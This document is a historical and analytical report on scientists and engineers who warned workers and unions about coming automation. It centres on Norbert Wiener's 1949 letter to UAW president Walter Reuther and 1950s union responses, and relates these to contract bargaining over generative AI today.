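# Technologists Who Warned Workers and Unions About the Automation They Were Building

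## What a direct warning is, and what a union can do with one

Since 1949 some scientists, engineers and machine makers have told workers and their unions what a coming technology could do to their jobs. The best-known early case is the mathematician Norbert Wiener's letter to the head of the United Auto Workers (UAW), an American union. Similar warnings followed in Norway and Britain in the 1970s. The subject came up again with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). Staff at companies that train and sell general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now know things about other people's jobs that those workers don't know.

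In this report, a technologist is a scientist, engineer, programmer or manufacturer with first-hand technical knowledge of a system that could replace or change work. A direct warning is information about coming automation that a technologist gives to workers or their union without going through the employer. Automation means having machines do tasks that people were paid to do, including tasks that require judgment.

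### Direct warnings and their near relatives

Wiener's letter of August 13, 1949, which circulates online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), fits the definition closely. He told Reuther that an inexpensive computing machine, wired to instruments and moving parts, would lead to "the factory without employees". He guessed when this would happen and offered to let the union use his technical ideas. Reuther could write back and ask questions, which is much of what makes a direct warning useful.

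A public forecast is not addressed to anyone in particular. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," said Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in 2023. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, quotes the remark alongside similar ones from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. A remark like Altman's may alarm a union's members, but it names no workplace, product or date, so a negotiator cannot base a contract clause on it. Employers also hear it at the same time as everyone else.

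Whistleblowing is disclosure by an insider of wrongdoing or danger, to a body or person able to act on it. In October 2026, for example, whistleblowers and union leaders testified at a New York City hearing on AI and work, as WNY Labor Today reported in *As Artificial Intelligence 'Threatens' Workers, Union Leaders & Whistleblowers Testify* (2026). A direct warning needs no wrongdoing. Selling a machine that does a clerk's work is ordinarily lawful, so a regulator may have nothing to investigate, while the clerk's union has a great deal to discuss. (Whether the law protects the technologist who speaks up is a separate question.)

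Employers can also arrange consultation themselves. The American health care company Kaiser Permanente agreed with an alliance of unions to bring workers' input into its decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*. This is a form of worker voice, which means any standing way for workers to influence decisions at work, such as a union, a works council (a body that employees elect inside a firm) or a seat on a committee. Because Kaiser's arrangement is part of a negotiated deal, it is more secure than an invitation that management can withdraw. Still, workers in any such arrangement hear about a system from the employer, usually after the employer has become interested in it. Unless a law or contract entitles them to more, the employer chooses what to tell them and when.

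Often nobody tells workers about the automation. Staff at the Tacoma News Tribune learned of an AI rewriting tool from its output. A reporter noticed that a colleague's article about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar had reappeared in choppy prose without his byline. She sent the link around, and the staff eventually found that their employer, McClatchy Media, had fed the piece to the tool. In *What We're Reading*, Phillips relays the story from a regional labor newspaper.

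### Unions, bargaining and strikes

A union is an organization of workers that deals with an employer on behalf of all of them. An employer can refuse better terms to one worker much more easily than to a whole workforce. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates a binding contract on pay and conditions with one or more employers.

The rules vary by country. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, oversees bargaining in most private firms. According to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, once employees have chosen a union, the employer must meet it at reasonable times and bargain in good faith over wages, hours, safety practices and similar matters. Neither side has to agree to anything. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, called an impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect.

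An employer does not have to negotiate some operational decisions, but it must still bargain over their effects on employees. A union that cannot stop a firm from buying an automated system can therefore insist on talks about who moves, who retrains and what those who leave will get. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, the employer must also provide relevant information that the union requests, but a union that has never heard of a system does not know to ask about it.

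A strike puts pressure on an employer that refuses the union's demands, because the employer loses output for as long as the strike lasts, while the workers lose pay. American employers may not fire people who strike for better pay or conditions, but may replace them in some circumstances, as the NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* explains. Workers who strike in breach of a no-strike clause in their contract generally lose the protection against being fired.

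The threat of a strike can be enough to win concessions. Journalists at Reuters had been bargaining for a year when they voted overwhelmingly in November 2026 to authorize a strike. In December their union had a tentative contract with a 12% raise and limits on AI, as Lindsay reported in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (2026).

Few American workers can make such a threat. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026) puts union membership at 5.9% of private-sector workers, 1.3% in professional and technical services and 0.8% in finance. Many people in those two industries do desk work that generative AI can do, and a technologist who wanted to warn them would usually find no union to contact. Large strikes have also become rarer. The Bureau's *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) counts 30 strikes and lockouts of 1,000 or more workers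 that began in 2025, compared with 470 in 1952, three years after Wiener's letter.

### Why the contract's dates matter

Union contracts usually run for years. In April, the Writers Guild of America (2026), the union of American screenwriters, ratified a four-year contract that lasts until May 1, 2030. Three years had been customary, and the studios had pushed for five, according to Screen Daily. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Major wage settlements by jurisdiction (aggregated) and quarter* (2025) lists average lengths of between 38.8 and 48.3 months for large Canadian agreements in the first three quarters of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Shorter CBA Lifespans Could Be a Boon for Unions* (2020) reports that of 425 new U.S. contracts in the first half of 2020, when the pandemic may have been shortening terms, 27% ran two years or less and 27% ran more than three, leaving 46% in between.

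The NLRB states that an American employer may refuse to discuss any change to a contract's terms while the contract is in force. So a union that learns of a new system in the second year of a contract may have to wait until the fourth to negotiate protections backed by the threat of a strike.

For the same reason, unions and employers also bargain over the length of a contract. Bispinck found in *Immer länger?!* (2026) that German pay agreements averaged 12 months in 1980 and a record 25.4 months in 2025. He explains that unions generally want short terms, so that they can respond quickly to the economy, while employers want long ones, so that they can plan. Unions have sometimes accepted longer contracts in exchange for something they wanted more. In 1987 the German metal industry signed for 36 months in a deal that also cut the working week. Such a trade matters more when automation is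 coming. An employer that knows about a system has good reason to want an extra year of a contract that doesn't mention it, and a union that doesn't know about the system may agree to that year for little in return.

### An invented example

An imaginary insurer pays 1,000 claims clerks $60,000 each a year. Their union is about to sign a three-year contract that starts on January 1, 2027. An engineer at a software firm knows that a system able to do 30% of the clerks' work will go on sale on July 1, 2028, halfway through the contract, for $3 million a year. Installation takes six months, so from January 2029 the insurer could do without 300 clerks, saving $18 million a year in pay, or $15 million after paying for the system.

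Suppose the engineer calls the union on December 1, 2026, while the talks are open. The payroll is $60 million, so half a percentage point on the pay raise costs the insurer $300,000 a year. The union can offer to give up that half point in return for notice of new systems, retraining, and a ban on layoffs caused by those systems. The insurer might accept if it had no plans to buy one, but if it already knew of the engineer's system it would ask for far more, since the ban could cost it up to $15 million in 2029 alone. Alternatively, the union could hold out for an 18-month contract, so that the next talks take place when the system reaches the market, before anyone has installed it.

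If the engineer instead calls on February 1, 2027, both sides have already signed a contract that doesn't mention automation and includes a no-strike clause. The insurer may decline to reopen it. The union can still request information about purchasing plans, demand bargaining over the effects once the insurer acts, and urge members to train for other work. But it cannot strike for a new clause until the end of 2029, so a two-month delay in the call delays the union's first real negotiation over the system by three years. By then the system will have been running for a year, and a walkout by the 700 remaining clerks would stop less of the work than a walkout by 1,000 would have.

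If the clerks had no union, even the early call would leave them little time. A new American union takes 463 days on average to get its first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). A union formed on January 1, 2027 that matched that average would have its contract 84 days before the system went on sale. That doesn't count the months of organizing needed to form the union.

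### What each side knows

The engineer in the example could tell the union what the system does, when it will be for sale and what it will cost. With the first two facts, the union can work out which jobs to worry about and which contract has to contain the protection. Whether an employer buys the system depends largely on its cost, which unions may be tempted to overlook. The insurer would buy it at $3 million a year but would keep its clerks if the price were $20 million.

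Technologists rarely know all this precisely. Wiener guessed at a crisis in ten to twenty years, or mass unemployment within two if a war drew workers into the services. For a union on three-year contracts, the first guess falls between the fourth contract and the seventh, and the second falls within the current one. Such guesses are a reason to start thinking, but they are hard to write into a proposal. A technologist who sells a system also has an interest in overstating what it can do. Wiener's word carried more weight because he had just turned down a company that wanted his advice on building such machines.

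The union knows the work. *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports that UNITE HERE Local 34, which represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, documented jobs shrinking without mass layoffs. The union calls this "passive automation". An engineer who knew only the software could have predicted which tasks it would take over, but probably not that jobs would shrink this way.

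A union also knows what its members would fight for, which varies. Hsu and Martin (2026), in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI*, found some unions seeking protection from AI while the building trades were profiting from the boom in data centers. The union also knows its bargaining strength, which depends on when the contract expires, whether members would vote to strike, and how long they could last without pay. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need "countervailing power" as employers bring in AI, but an engineer's warning does not give them any.

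### Five steps from warning to result

A warning can fail at several points, so it helps to ask of each case how far it got.

1. The union received the warning. It reached someone with the authority to act on it. Wiener wrote that he had already tried to reach the labor movement, without success.
2. The union understood it. Its officers could say which jobs the system would affect, roughly when, and why an employer would want it.
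3. The union turned it into a demand, either on an employer or on lawmakers. Unions in Ontario's public sector did this with AI in 2026, but an arbitration ruling showed that employers were resisting, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).
4. The union won the demand in a contract or a law. The result may be a single clause or a full technology agreement, which is a contract between a union and an employer that governs how the employer introduces new technical systems. Some contracts at Microsoft, for instance, oblige the company to notify the union when AI affects work, as CWA's *It's in Your Contract* describes.
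5. Somebody enforced it. After the 2026 ratification one of the WGA's two presidents said that the guilds would now turn to "the core work of enforcing" the contract.

The wording from step four largely determines what is possible at step five. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, which the teachers' union AFT (2026) lists among its recent wins, forbids layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. To enforce it, the union would have to show that AI caused a given layoff, and the university could blame its budget or falling enrollment instead. The ban also would not apply if jobs shrank without layoffs, as they did at Yale.

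### Why a later success does not prove that the warning caused it

If a union wins a good clause two years after hearing from an engineer, the warning may not be the reason, because the union may have learned of the technology elsewhere. The Tacoma reporters had no engineer to warn them, but their union still made AI policy a centerpiece of its contract campaign. Unions also adopt clauses from other unions' contracts. The DAIR Institute's *Contract Language* notes that an inventory at the University of California, Berkeley holds technology provisions from more than 175 agreements, drawn from a review of over 500 contracts. Any negotiator can copy from it.

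A union's bargaining strength could also explain its success. The Reuters journalists got their AI terms within weeks of authorizing a strike, and a union in that position might have won them without inside knowledge. Or the employer may have agreed to the clause in return for little because it had no plans to automate, as the insurer in the example might have done. People also retell the warnings that came before a victory and forget those that nobody acted on, which distorts the record.

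A forecast that comes true does not show that the warning worked. The essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. Wiener was right about the job losses, but his approaches to labor never led to the coordinated planning he wanted.

Better evidence would be minutes in which officers discuss the warning, followed by a demand that repeats details only the technologist could have supplied. A comparison with a similar union that faced the same technology but received no warning would help more. Such pairs are hard to find and the known cases are few, so a historian can usually show at most that a warning contributed. Failures need the same caution. If a union understood a warning perfectly and made the right demand, but lost because it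 had no credible strike threat, its loss is little evidence of whether the warning was any good.

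## Norbert Wiener's letter to the United Auto Workers, 1949

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). During the Second World War he and the engineer Julian Bigelow developed a radar-guided system for aiming anti-aircraft guns, though it never saw combat. Wiener learned from Bigelow about feedback, the engineering principle by which a machine uses the measured result of its last action to correct the next one, as a thermostat does when it switches a furnace on and off. He came to think that the human nervous system also works by feedback, and in 1948 he published *Cybernetics*, which founded a science of control and communication in animals and machines. His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman give a short account of this work in Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener*.

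By then he believed that scientists were responsible for what others did with their work. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for information relevant to guided missiles, Wiener (1947) refused in an open letter in the *Atlantic Monthly*. Factory automation worried him as well. In a passage of *Cybernetics* that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that the automatic factory would arrive as soon as people were willing to put into it the kind of engineering effort that had gone into wartime radar.

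### From General Electric to Walter Reuther

In the spring of 1949 Philip Alger, of General Electric's Industrial Controls Department in Schenectady, New York, visited Wiener for advice on servomechanisms (devices that use feedback to hold a machine part at a chosen position or speed) and invited him to give a talk. Wiener refused. In May Edward Lynch, of the company's works in Lynn, Massachusetts, proposed a lecture to the control engineers there, and Wiener refused again. According to Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, Wiener considered keeping his ideas to himself, as he had with the missile work, but realized that this would not keep others quiet.

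So Wiener went to the unions. He had sympathized with the labor movement since covering the textile strikes in Lawrence, Massachusetts, as a young journalist in Boston. He first contacted a researcher he knew on a union's staff, but nothing came of it. Then he tried an official of the typographers' union, but the unionists were occupied with immediate struggles and had little attention for a danger that was years away. Noble doesn't say which union employed the researcher, or what Wiener told either of them. On August 13 Wiener wrote to Reuther, explaining that he was trying again because labor's new leaders seemed to have risen above "the point of view of the shop".

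Wiener's letter mentioned only "one of the leading industrial corporations." Noble's account makes General Electric the obvious candidate. If so, Wiener was in one respect writing to the wrong union, because the United Electrical Workers had the most immediate reason to ask what the company wanted from an expert on servomechanisms. General Electric's workers in Schenectady belonged to that union's Local 301, whose paper, Electrical Union News (1949), was reporting on a walkout at the Lynn plant that same month. Reuther had no contract with the company, and because Wiener did not name it, Reuther could not pass the information on to the union that did.

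### The machine in the letter

Wiener told Reuther that he would have advised the company to build a system around a small, fast, inexpensive computer. Instruments such as photoelectric cells and thermometers would supply it with numbers describing what was going on in the factory. The computer would calculate a response, also in numbers, and other equipment would turn those numbers into the movement of shafts, which could drive almost any machinery. Sensors, which Wiener called "proper sense organs," would send the shafts' positions back to the computer. If the computer set a shaft to turn 90 degrees and a sensor measured only 88, the computer would turn it two degrees more, the kind of correction skilled workers make all day by hand and eye.

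To set up the machine for a particular job, someone had to put the sequence of steps on a tape. Engineers called this "taping", and it is now called programming. Wiener explained the machine more fully in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay he wrote for the New York Times, which did not print it at the time. In the excerpts that Markoff eventually published there, Wiener calls taping a job "for an intelligent man rather than for a deft man", and most of Reuther's members fell into the second group. Everything apart from the taping was repetitive equipment that manufacturers could mass-produce.

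The tape is also why Wiener called the machine "extremely flexible". An automatic machine tool of the time did one job, and Noble explains that converting it to another cost so much that the tool paid only in high-volume production. Smaller batches still needed a skilled machinist using a general-purpose tool. With Wiener's machine, a factory could change the tape instead, and so automate many more kinds of work.

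How far automation would spread depended on cost, about which Wiener said little. In the essay he admitted that nobody could yet tell when it would make economic sense to use the machine instead of people. He told Reuther that the computer would be inexpensive but gave no price for it, or for the sensors, the shafts and the skilled labor of taping, so a union could not have worked out from the letter which employers would buy first.

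### Ten to twenty years, or two

Wiener guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. He guessed two years in case of war, assuming that employers would make a concentrated effort to replace the workers who had gone into the services. In the letter he only implied that the machines would keep these jobs after the war because they were cheaper and more efficient, but he later said so explicitly at a dinner for managers in Manhattan, Time reported.

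Wiener also argued that machines would drive down the pay of workers who competed with them. Any labor that competes with slave labor, he wrote, "must accept the conditions of work of slave labor", whether the slaves are human or mechanical. Suppose a machine can do an hour of an assembler's work for 50 cents. An employer has no reason to pay an assembler more than that for the same output, so the assembler accepts 50 cents or leaves. The argument concerned a union even in a plant with no layoffs, because it applied to workers who kept their jobs as well as to those who lost them. Wiener (1950) repeats it almost word for word in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

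Wiener told Reuther that turning down the company would not prevent any of this. If he didn't give industrialists the method, it was "merely a question of time" before somebody else did, since the ideas were "very much in the air". He was right that others had the same ideas. *Machines Without Men*, an article by Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown in the business magazine Fortune in 1946, described a factory with sensors, computers, feedback controls and "hand-arm machines", or industrial robots. Noble found that the article had inspired Lowell Holmes, a General Electric engineer in Schenectady, to attempt automatic control of machine tools. So engineers in the town Alger came from had been thinking about the problem without Wiener's help.

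Wiener held inventors responsible for their inventions. That put him in an awkward position because, as Triclot (2006) points out in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, he knew that invention had become collective and that no individual could hold an idea back for long. Since withholding an idea would only delay it, Wiener chose to publicize it, hoping that the people the machines would affect could at least hear about them from someone friendly.

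### What Wiener asked the union to do

Wiener first asked Reuther to take enough interest in the replacement of human judgment by machines to "formulate a policy" on it. He then suggested two policies and promised to support either one loyally, without pay.

Under one plan, labor would "steal a march" on the corporations by taking part in making the machines, with the profits going to an organization dedicated to the benefit of labor. If automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, workers can protect themselves by becoming owners. But a union would have needed capital, engineers and a factory, and it would have been selling machines that put its own or another union's members out of work. Wiener didn't discuss how the organization would divide its profits among those workers.

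The alternative was "complete suppression" of the ideas. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, in which Wiener insists that others would soon arrive at the same ideas whatever he did. He and the UAW could have suppressed little more than his own contribution.

If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labor policy and give it his ideas. He admitted that he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust with them and strong enough to keep control of the results.

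Wiener's letter contained no proposals that Reuther could have put to an employer. Wiener didn't mention advance notice of new machines, retraining, shorter hours or pay for displaced workers. A union negotiator could have found more proposals in Leaver and Brown's Fortune article, even though they were trying to sell automation to managers. They expected "waves of temporary unemployment" and recommended extensive training programs, higher wages and a working week that might shrink to two or three days.

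Wiener offered the UAW help, including chapters of his next book. That help could have filled the gaps in his letter, and a few meetings with the union's staff might have turned his warning into proposals.

### Reuther's answer, and what became of it

Reuther replied by telegram on August 17, four days after the date on the letter. He said he was "deeply interested" and wanted to talk as soon as possible after the union's negotiations with the Ford Motor Company, and he asked whether Wiener could come to Detroit. Noble (1995) prints both the letter and the telegram in *Progress without People*.

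The condition about Ford reflected a real fight over pensions. The September issue of the UAW's newspaper, UAW (1949), carried a front-page headline telling Ford to negotiate or get notice that the contract would end. The same page had a photograph from a pension rally where Ford workers with more than 35 years' service sat with the union's leaders. Those workers needed pensions soon, whereas the crisis Wiener predicted was at least ten years away unless there was a war. The typographers had also put a present struggle ahead of a distant one, though they had shown less interest in Wiener.

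In 1950 the UAW signed a five-year contract with General Motors and made similar deals with Ford and Chrysler. The contracts protected the companies from annual strikes, and the union gave up bargaining over some issues in exchange for pensions, health benefits and cost-of-living raises. If the UAW kept signing contracts of that length, it would negotiate only about twice before the earliest date in Wiener's peacetime forecast. It is unclear whether anyone at the union raised his warning while preparing for those talks.

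The two men stayed in contact after the Ford negotiations. The Reuther Library at Wayne State University in Detroit keeps copies of their correspondence about labor and automated manufacturing. Triclot writes that they exchanged letters for a few years and considered setting up a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change. Scientists would then have been available whenever a union heard of a new machine. The council was never set up, "for different reasons" that Triclot doesn't explain.

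He also gives no date for a meeting between Wiener and Reuther. He writes that Wiener met union leaders or managers several times, but doesn't make clear whether Reuther was one of them. Nor does he document who would have sat on the council, who would have paid for it, or which side let the plan drop. There is little evidence that the plan was dropped because of Reuther's crowded schedule or Wiener's impatience with union officials.

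A later letter from Wiener to Reuther suggests that their discussion had widened to include politics. Writing early in the Korean War, which began in June 1950, Wiener warned that preparing for war would slow social progress and perhaps reverse it. He thought certain businessmen and military men would welcome the chance "to get rid once and for all of the labor unions", and that the trend could easily turn into fascism. Noble quotes the letter as evidence that Wiener saw militarism and the attack on labor as connected.

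Wiener's direct warning in 1949 reached Reuther, who had the authority to act on it and took it seriously, but there is no sign that it became a demand on an employer. Reuther later warned Congress about automation, when he could point to machines already in use. Time's *Automation* reported that he cited an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what 117 had once done.

Accounts differ on how hard Wiener tried to reach labor leaders. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes a paper describing an "active outreach" that left him frustrated and suspecting that labor leaders had few tools for thinking about the future of labor itself. A commenter on the essay replies that he did little more than write a few letters to two or three officials. Noble's account, in which two failed contacts preceded the letter to Reuther, is closer to the commenter's. Wiener had no organization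 behind him, and after the war he turned his research toward medicine and artificial limbs.

### Warning everyone else

Wiener was also trying to reach the public. The New York Times had asked him in 1949 for an article on the coming machine age. He wrote a draft, and then a second one when the Sunday editor disliked the first. In August, the month of his letter to Reuther, the paper asked him to send the first draft again so that it could combine the two. Wiener was traveling in Mexico, found the request a nuisance and gave up. As Markoff recounts, the second draft lay in MIT's archives until a researcher came across it in December 2012. Readers in 1949 missed his prediction that, if industry went on valuing people as it did, the new machines would bring an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty".

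His 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, did reach the public. In it he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He blamed the way business adopts machines as much as the machines. Industrialists, he wrote, would flood industry with the new tools wherever they seemed to promise immediate profits, whatever the long-term damage. That August he told the Brooklyn Daily Eagle that Moscow and the new mechanical brains might together drive the country into a "decade or more of ruin and despair", according to a story that Afflictor reproduces.

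Managers gave Wiener a better hearing than he might have expected. At the Manhattan dinner, a vice president of Remington Rand described the company's UNIVAC computer, which could calculate a payroll for 10,000 employees in 40 minutes. He was not worried, because he thought people had always accepted new tools gradually. Luther Gulick, the president of the Institute of Public Administration, was less sure. He thought the machines could replace 78.4% of the men in factories with more than 100 workers and 16.5% of white-collar employees, and he expected them to replace some 7.5 million workers within ten years. Time doesn't report how Gulick arrived at such exact percentages. He presented his numbers to a society of managers, but they would still have been useful to a union because they distinguished factory from office work and gave a period.

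In December 1959, just after the earliest date in his forecast to Reuther, Wiener gave a lecture reviewing his predictions, which he published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). It contains almost nothing about jobs, although he had once wanted to help a union prepare for mass unemployment. His interest had moved to machines that learn, such as a checkers program that could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He feared that such machines would act too fast for people to understand and stop them in time. Even his industrial example is about losing control of a machine. An automatic bottle factory with orders to produce as much as possible bankrupts its owner, who finds out too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

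### Was the forecast wrong?

Bailey observes in *Were the Luddites right?* that the mass unemployment Wiener predicted did not occur. The Korean War, which began ten months after the letter, did not cause a collapse in employment, but it took far fewer workers out of the factories than the Second World War had, so it did not fully test the wartime half of his forecast. The peacetime half did not depend on such a war, and there was no depression of any kind from 1959 to 1969, let alone one worse than that of the 1930s.

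Critics think Wiener considered the jobs that machines would take but overlooked how economies create new ones. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* illustrates the point with an imaginary economy that makes only hot dogs and buns. A hot dog takes two units of labor and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labor produce ten hot dogs in buns. If a machine halves the labor needed for a hot dog, the same 30 units can produce 15 of each. Five units of labor move from hot dogs to buns, nobody is idle and everybody eats more. The essay concludes that Wiener had not absorbed standard economics and had relied too heavily on one argument that seemed strong to him.

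The example assumes that people want the extra five hot dogs, that workers who stop making hot dogs can make buns, and that making buns still requires people. Several commenters on the essay defend Wiener by rejecting the last assumption. His letter was about machines that replace labor "on the level not of energy, but of judgment". When engines replaced muscle, workers could move to jobs that needed eyes, hands and ordinary good sense. The commenters argue that if a machine can supply the good sense too, for less than a person needs to live on, a displaced worker who looks for another job will find a machine already doing it. One of them notes that Wiener said the average person would have nothing to sell that was worth buying only "taking the second revolution as accomplished", and argues that events have not refuted him because that revolution had not happened.

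This supports Wiener's reasoning better than his letter, which gave Reuther dates and tied them to a machine he believed engineers could already build. The computers of the next twenty years did payrolls and controlled some machine tools, but they did not come close to replacing the judgment of an average adult. Wiener had written that machines could do whatever people can do in a clear and intelligible way, which leaves out much ordinary work that people do well without being able to explain how. He expected machines to do the rest sooner than they could. For the routine factory jobs that machines did take over, the critics' answer was roughly right, because workers had other work to move to.

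IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) reports that service jobs largely replaced the American manufacturing jobs that disappeared, but usually at lower wages. It adds that factories were also moving to Mexico and Southeast Asia for cheaper labor, which had nothing to do with smart machines.

Employment statistics show that the catastrophe Wiener forecast did not happen on his schedule. The essay puts the American unemployment rate at about 6% when he was writing and about 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Great Depression. The one-point rise could come from automation, foreign competition or something else.

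The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so one commenter prefers the share of men who have or want a job, which he puts at 87.5% in 1950 and 70% about six decades later. The author answers that more young men were studying, that men were living longer past retirement, that a recession had pushed the figure down, and that more wives were earning, so some husbands had less need to work. All of these would lower the share even without automation. Neither side attempted the much closer study needed to separate their effects from automation's.

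Conway and Siegelman, speaking in 2014, thought that Wiener's prediction was finally starting to come true. They cited the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who had reported that computers and robots were now destroying jobs faster than they created them. Even if that was true, it was happening more than forty years later than Wiener had told Reuther it would.

National employment figures don't show how many UAW members would lose their jobs, or when, which is what Reuther most needed to know. An auto worker who lost a job at Ford and found a worse-paid one in a shop still counted as employed, but he had probably left the union. According to the paper quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, the 160,000 jobs that UAW members lost to automation were part of a decline in factory employment that began in the 1960s. If that is right, Wiener was close to right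 about the UAW, even on the timing, though he was badly wrong about the country as a whole.

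## Engineers and machine makers address the unions, 1955 to 1963

In November 1954 a UAW committee presented a report on automation to the union's bargaining conference in Detroit. The committee quoted the prediction of mass unemployment from Wiener's 1950 book without naming him. It could have found the prediction there without seeing his letter to Reuther. Another expert in the report thought automation was just the latest stage in the long history of mechanization. The committee noted that the experts disagreed and turned to what was already happening in the plants.

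Edmund Berkeley reprinted the report in Computers and Automation (1955), the magazine he edited for people who built and used computers. Much of its evidence came from employers, who had proudly described their new plants in the business press. The union had learned more about its industry from trade magazines than from Wiener's letter. A Ford spokesman had said that automation cut direct labor by 25 to 30%. In the foundry and engine divisions of one large car company, about 10,000 men were producing what had once taken more than 23,000, and only a big rise in total output had prevented widespread layoffs.

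The committee also used one economist's figures to suggest that American industry might be fully automated within ten years, and relied on another's view that one worker would then do the work of at least five. On those assumptions, 200,000 people could match the output of the UAW's million members in the auto industry. By 1964, productivity in car making had risen far less than fivefold.

Unlike Wiener, the committee attached demands to its forecast. It wanted retraining at company expense, seniority rights that let displaced workers transfer between plants, and preference for laid-off workers when other UAW plants in the area were hiring. It also asked for higher pay rates for automated jobs, though not in proportion to output. It argued that each operator was now responsible for far more equipment and production. On one engine part, five operators at two machines had made 38 pieces per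 man-hour, and now a single operator made more than 750. The committee wanted the union to negotiate the new rates itself instead of leaving them to an arbitrator.

The UAW's five-year contracts were about to expire, and the committee wanted short ones next. It reasoned that nobody could predict how fast productivity would grow, so a long contract would give up the union's freedom just when the union might need it most. In an article that the B.C. Lumber Worker printed in June 1955, Reuther wrote that the UAW also had engineers and other consultants working with its negotiating committees on job classifications and wage rates for automated work.

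### What the experts told the CIO

Reuther was by then also president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the federation to which the UAW belonged. At its convention in December 1954, the CIO had called on Congress to investigate automation. On April 14, 1955, it held a National Conference on Automation in Washington, mainly to build pressure for that investigation, according to Chester (1956) in *Labor Leaders on Automation*. In March, Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks had attacked "scaremongers" about automation, and Reuther had demanded an apology.

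The outside speakers were Senator Joseph O'Mahoney; Donald Campbell, an MIT engineer; John Diebold, who edited the magazine *Automatic Control* and ran a consulting firm; and Walter Buckingham, who taught industrial management at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Reuther had expected businessmen to take part, but Chester noted that no spokesman for industry gave a paper. The delegates therefore could not question the people who decided when to buy the machines. It is unclear whether the CIO did not invite industry spokesmen or they declined.

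Diebold told the delegates not to worry about jobs. He said the electronic and automation equipment industry had done $3 billion of business the year before and would absorb the workers whom automated plants no longer needed. Morris (1955), in *The facts about automation*, an article in a left-wing Canadian newspaper, reported two objections. Unemployment was nearly three times its October 1953 level, although the economy was in about the same condition. Some of the biggest equipment makers, such as General Electric and IBM, were also automating their own plants, so their growth might not bring many jobs.

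Diebold's other argument was about the Cold War, and it offered unions little practical advice. He said the countries led by the Soviet Union had more people, and automation could help make up the difference. He thought this alone would justify automation.

Buckingham was more helpful. According to Morris, he said that automated plants needed so few workers that companies could build them far from cities, in places where labor was scarce. He also said that equipment would become obsolete faster, which would encourage companies to move. Jobs would shift from production to services and distribution, where unions were weakest, and the industries best suited to automation employed the quarter of the labor force that was unionized. So Buckingham was warning the unions about their own survival as well as their members' jobs. The UAW's committee had already noticed that companies preferred to automate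 in new plants, but it had not said how this might affect the union's membership.

Even so, Buckingham thought the long-run outlook for labor was good. In *The CIO Faces Automation* (1955), Kolko found the CIO somewhat disappointed that the experts could not give it a more concrete picture. He mentions Campbell only briefly, as one of the reassuring speakers. James Stern, whom the UAW had assigned to follow automation, admitted that he had no answers either and described the answers he had seen as "a lot of speculation based on little knowledge."

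The union leaders gave more concrete examples than their guests. Reuther described plants that machined a complete engine block in 15 minutes but were already obsolete, because designers had plans to do it in 10 without anyone touching the block. James Carey of the electrical workers described a machine that assembled as many electronic units in little more than a minute as a worker did in a day. Joseph Beirne of the telephone workers said mechanization had eliminated about 17,000 operating jobs in 1954 alone.

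### The guaranteed annual wage

The UAW's main demand in the 1955 contract talks was a guaranteed annual wage. Under the plan, as Kolko describes it, if a worker was laid off after at least two years with the company, the employer would top up state unemployment benefits to a full 40-hour paycheck for up to a year. A company would owe at most 8% of its current payroll for this, and would also build up a reserve.

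Reuther told the conference that the guarantee would let a displaced worker retrain and relocate without the family suffering. The UAW's committee also expected that, by making layoffs expensive, the guarantee would lead companies to install machines when sales were growing and they had other jobs to offer, and to think harder before putting a new plant hundreds of miles from the old one.

In June 1955 Ford agreed to a much smaller plan, renamed supplemental unemployment benefits, and General Motors soon followed. The companies paid five cents into a fund for every hour that employees worked. Together with state benefits, the fund brought laid-off workers up to 65% of their take-home pay for four weeks and 60% for up to 22 more. For example, a worker who usually took home $80 a week and received $35 a week from the state would get $17 a week from the fund for the first four weeks and $13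 a week after that.

This was a substantial sum for someone waiting out a slack season, but it ran out after half a year for a worker whose job had gone for good. It also gave Ford little reason to time its automation carefully, because Ford owed no more than five cents an hour, or about $104 a year for each full-time worker, however many people it laid off. Ford and General Motors also got three-year contracts, which were shorter than the last ones but longer than the committee had wanted.

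Kolko had doubts about even the original plan, because it did nothing for people who had not yet found a job and might encourage a company to buy machines instead of hiring workers it would later have to pay for not working. A CIO staff member admitted privately that, with automation, the guaranteed wage might become "a glorified severance pay scheme."

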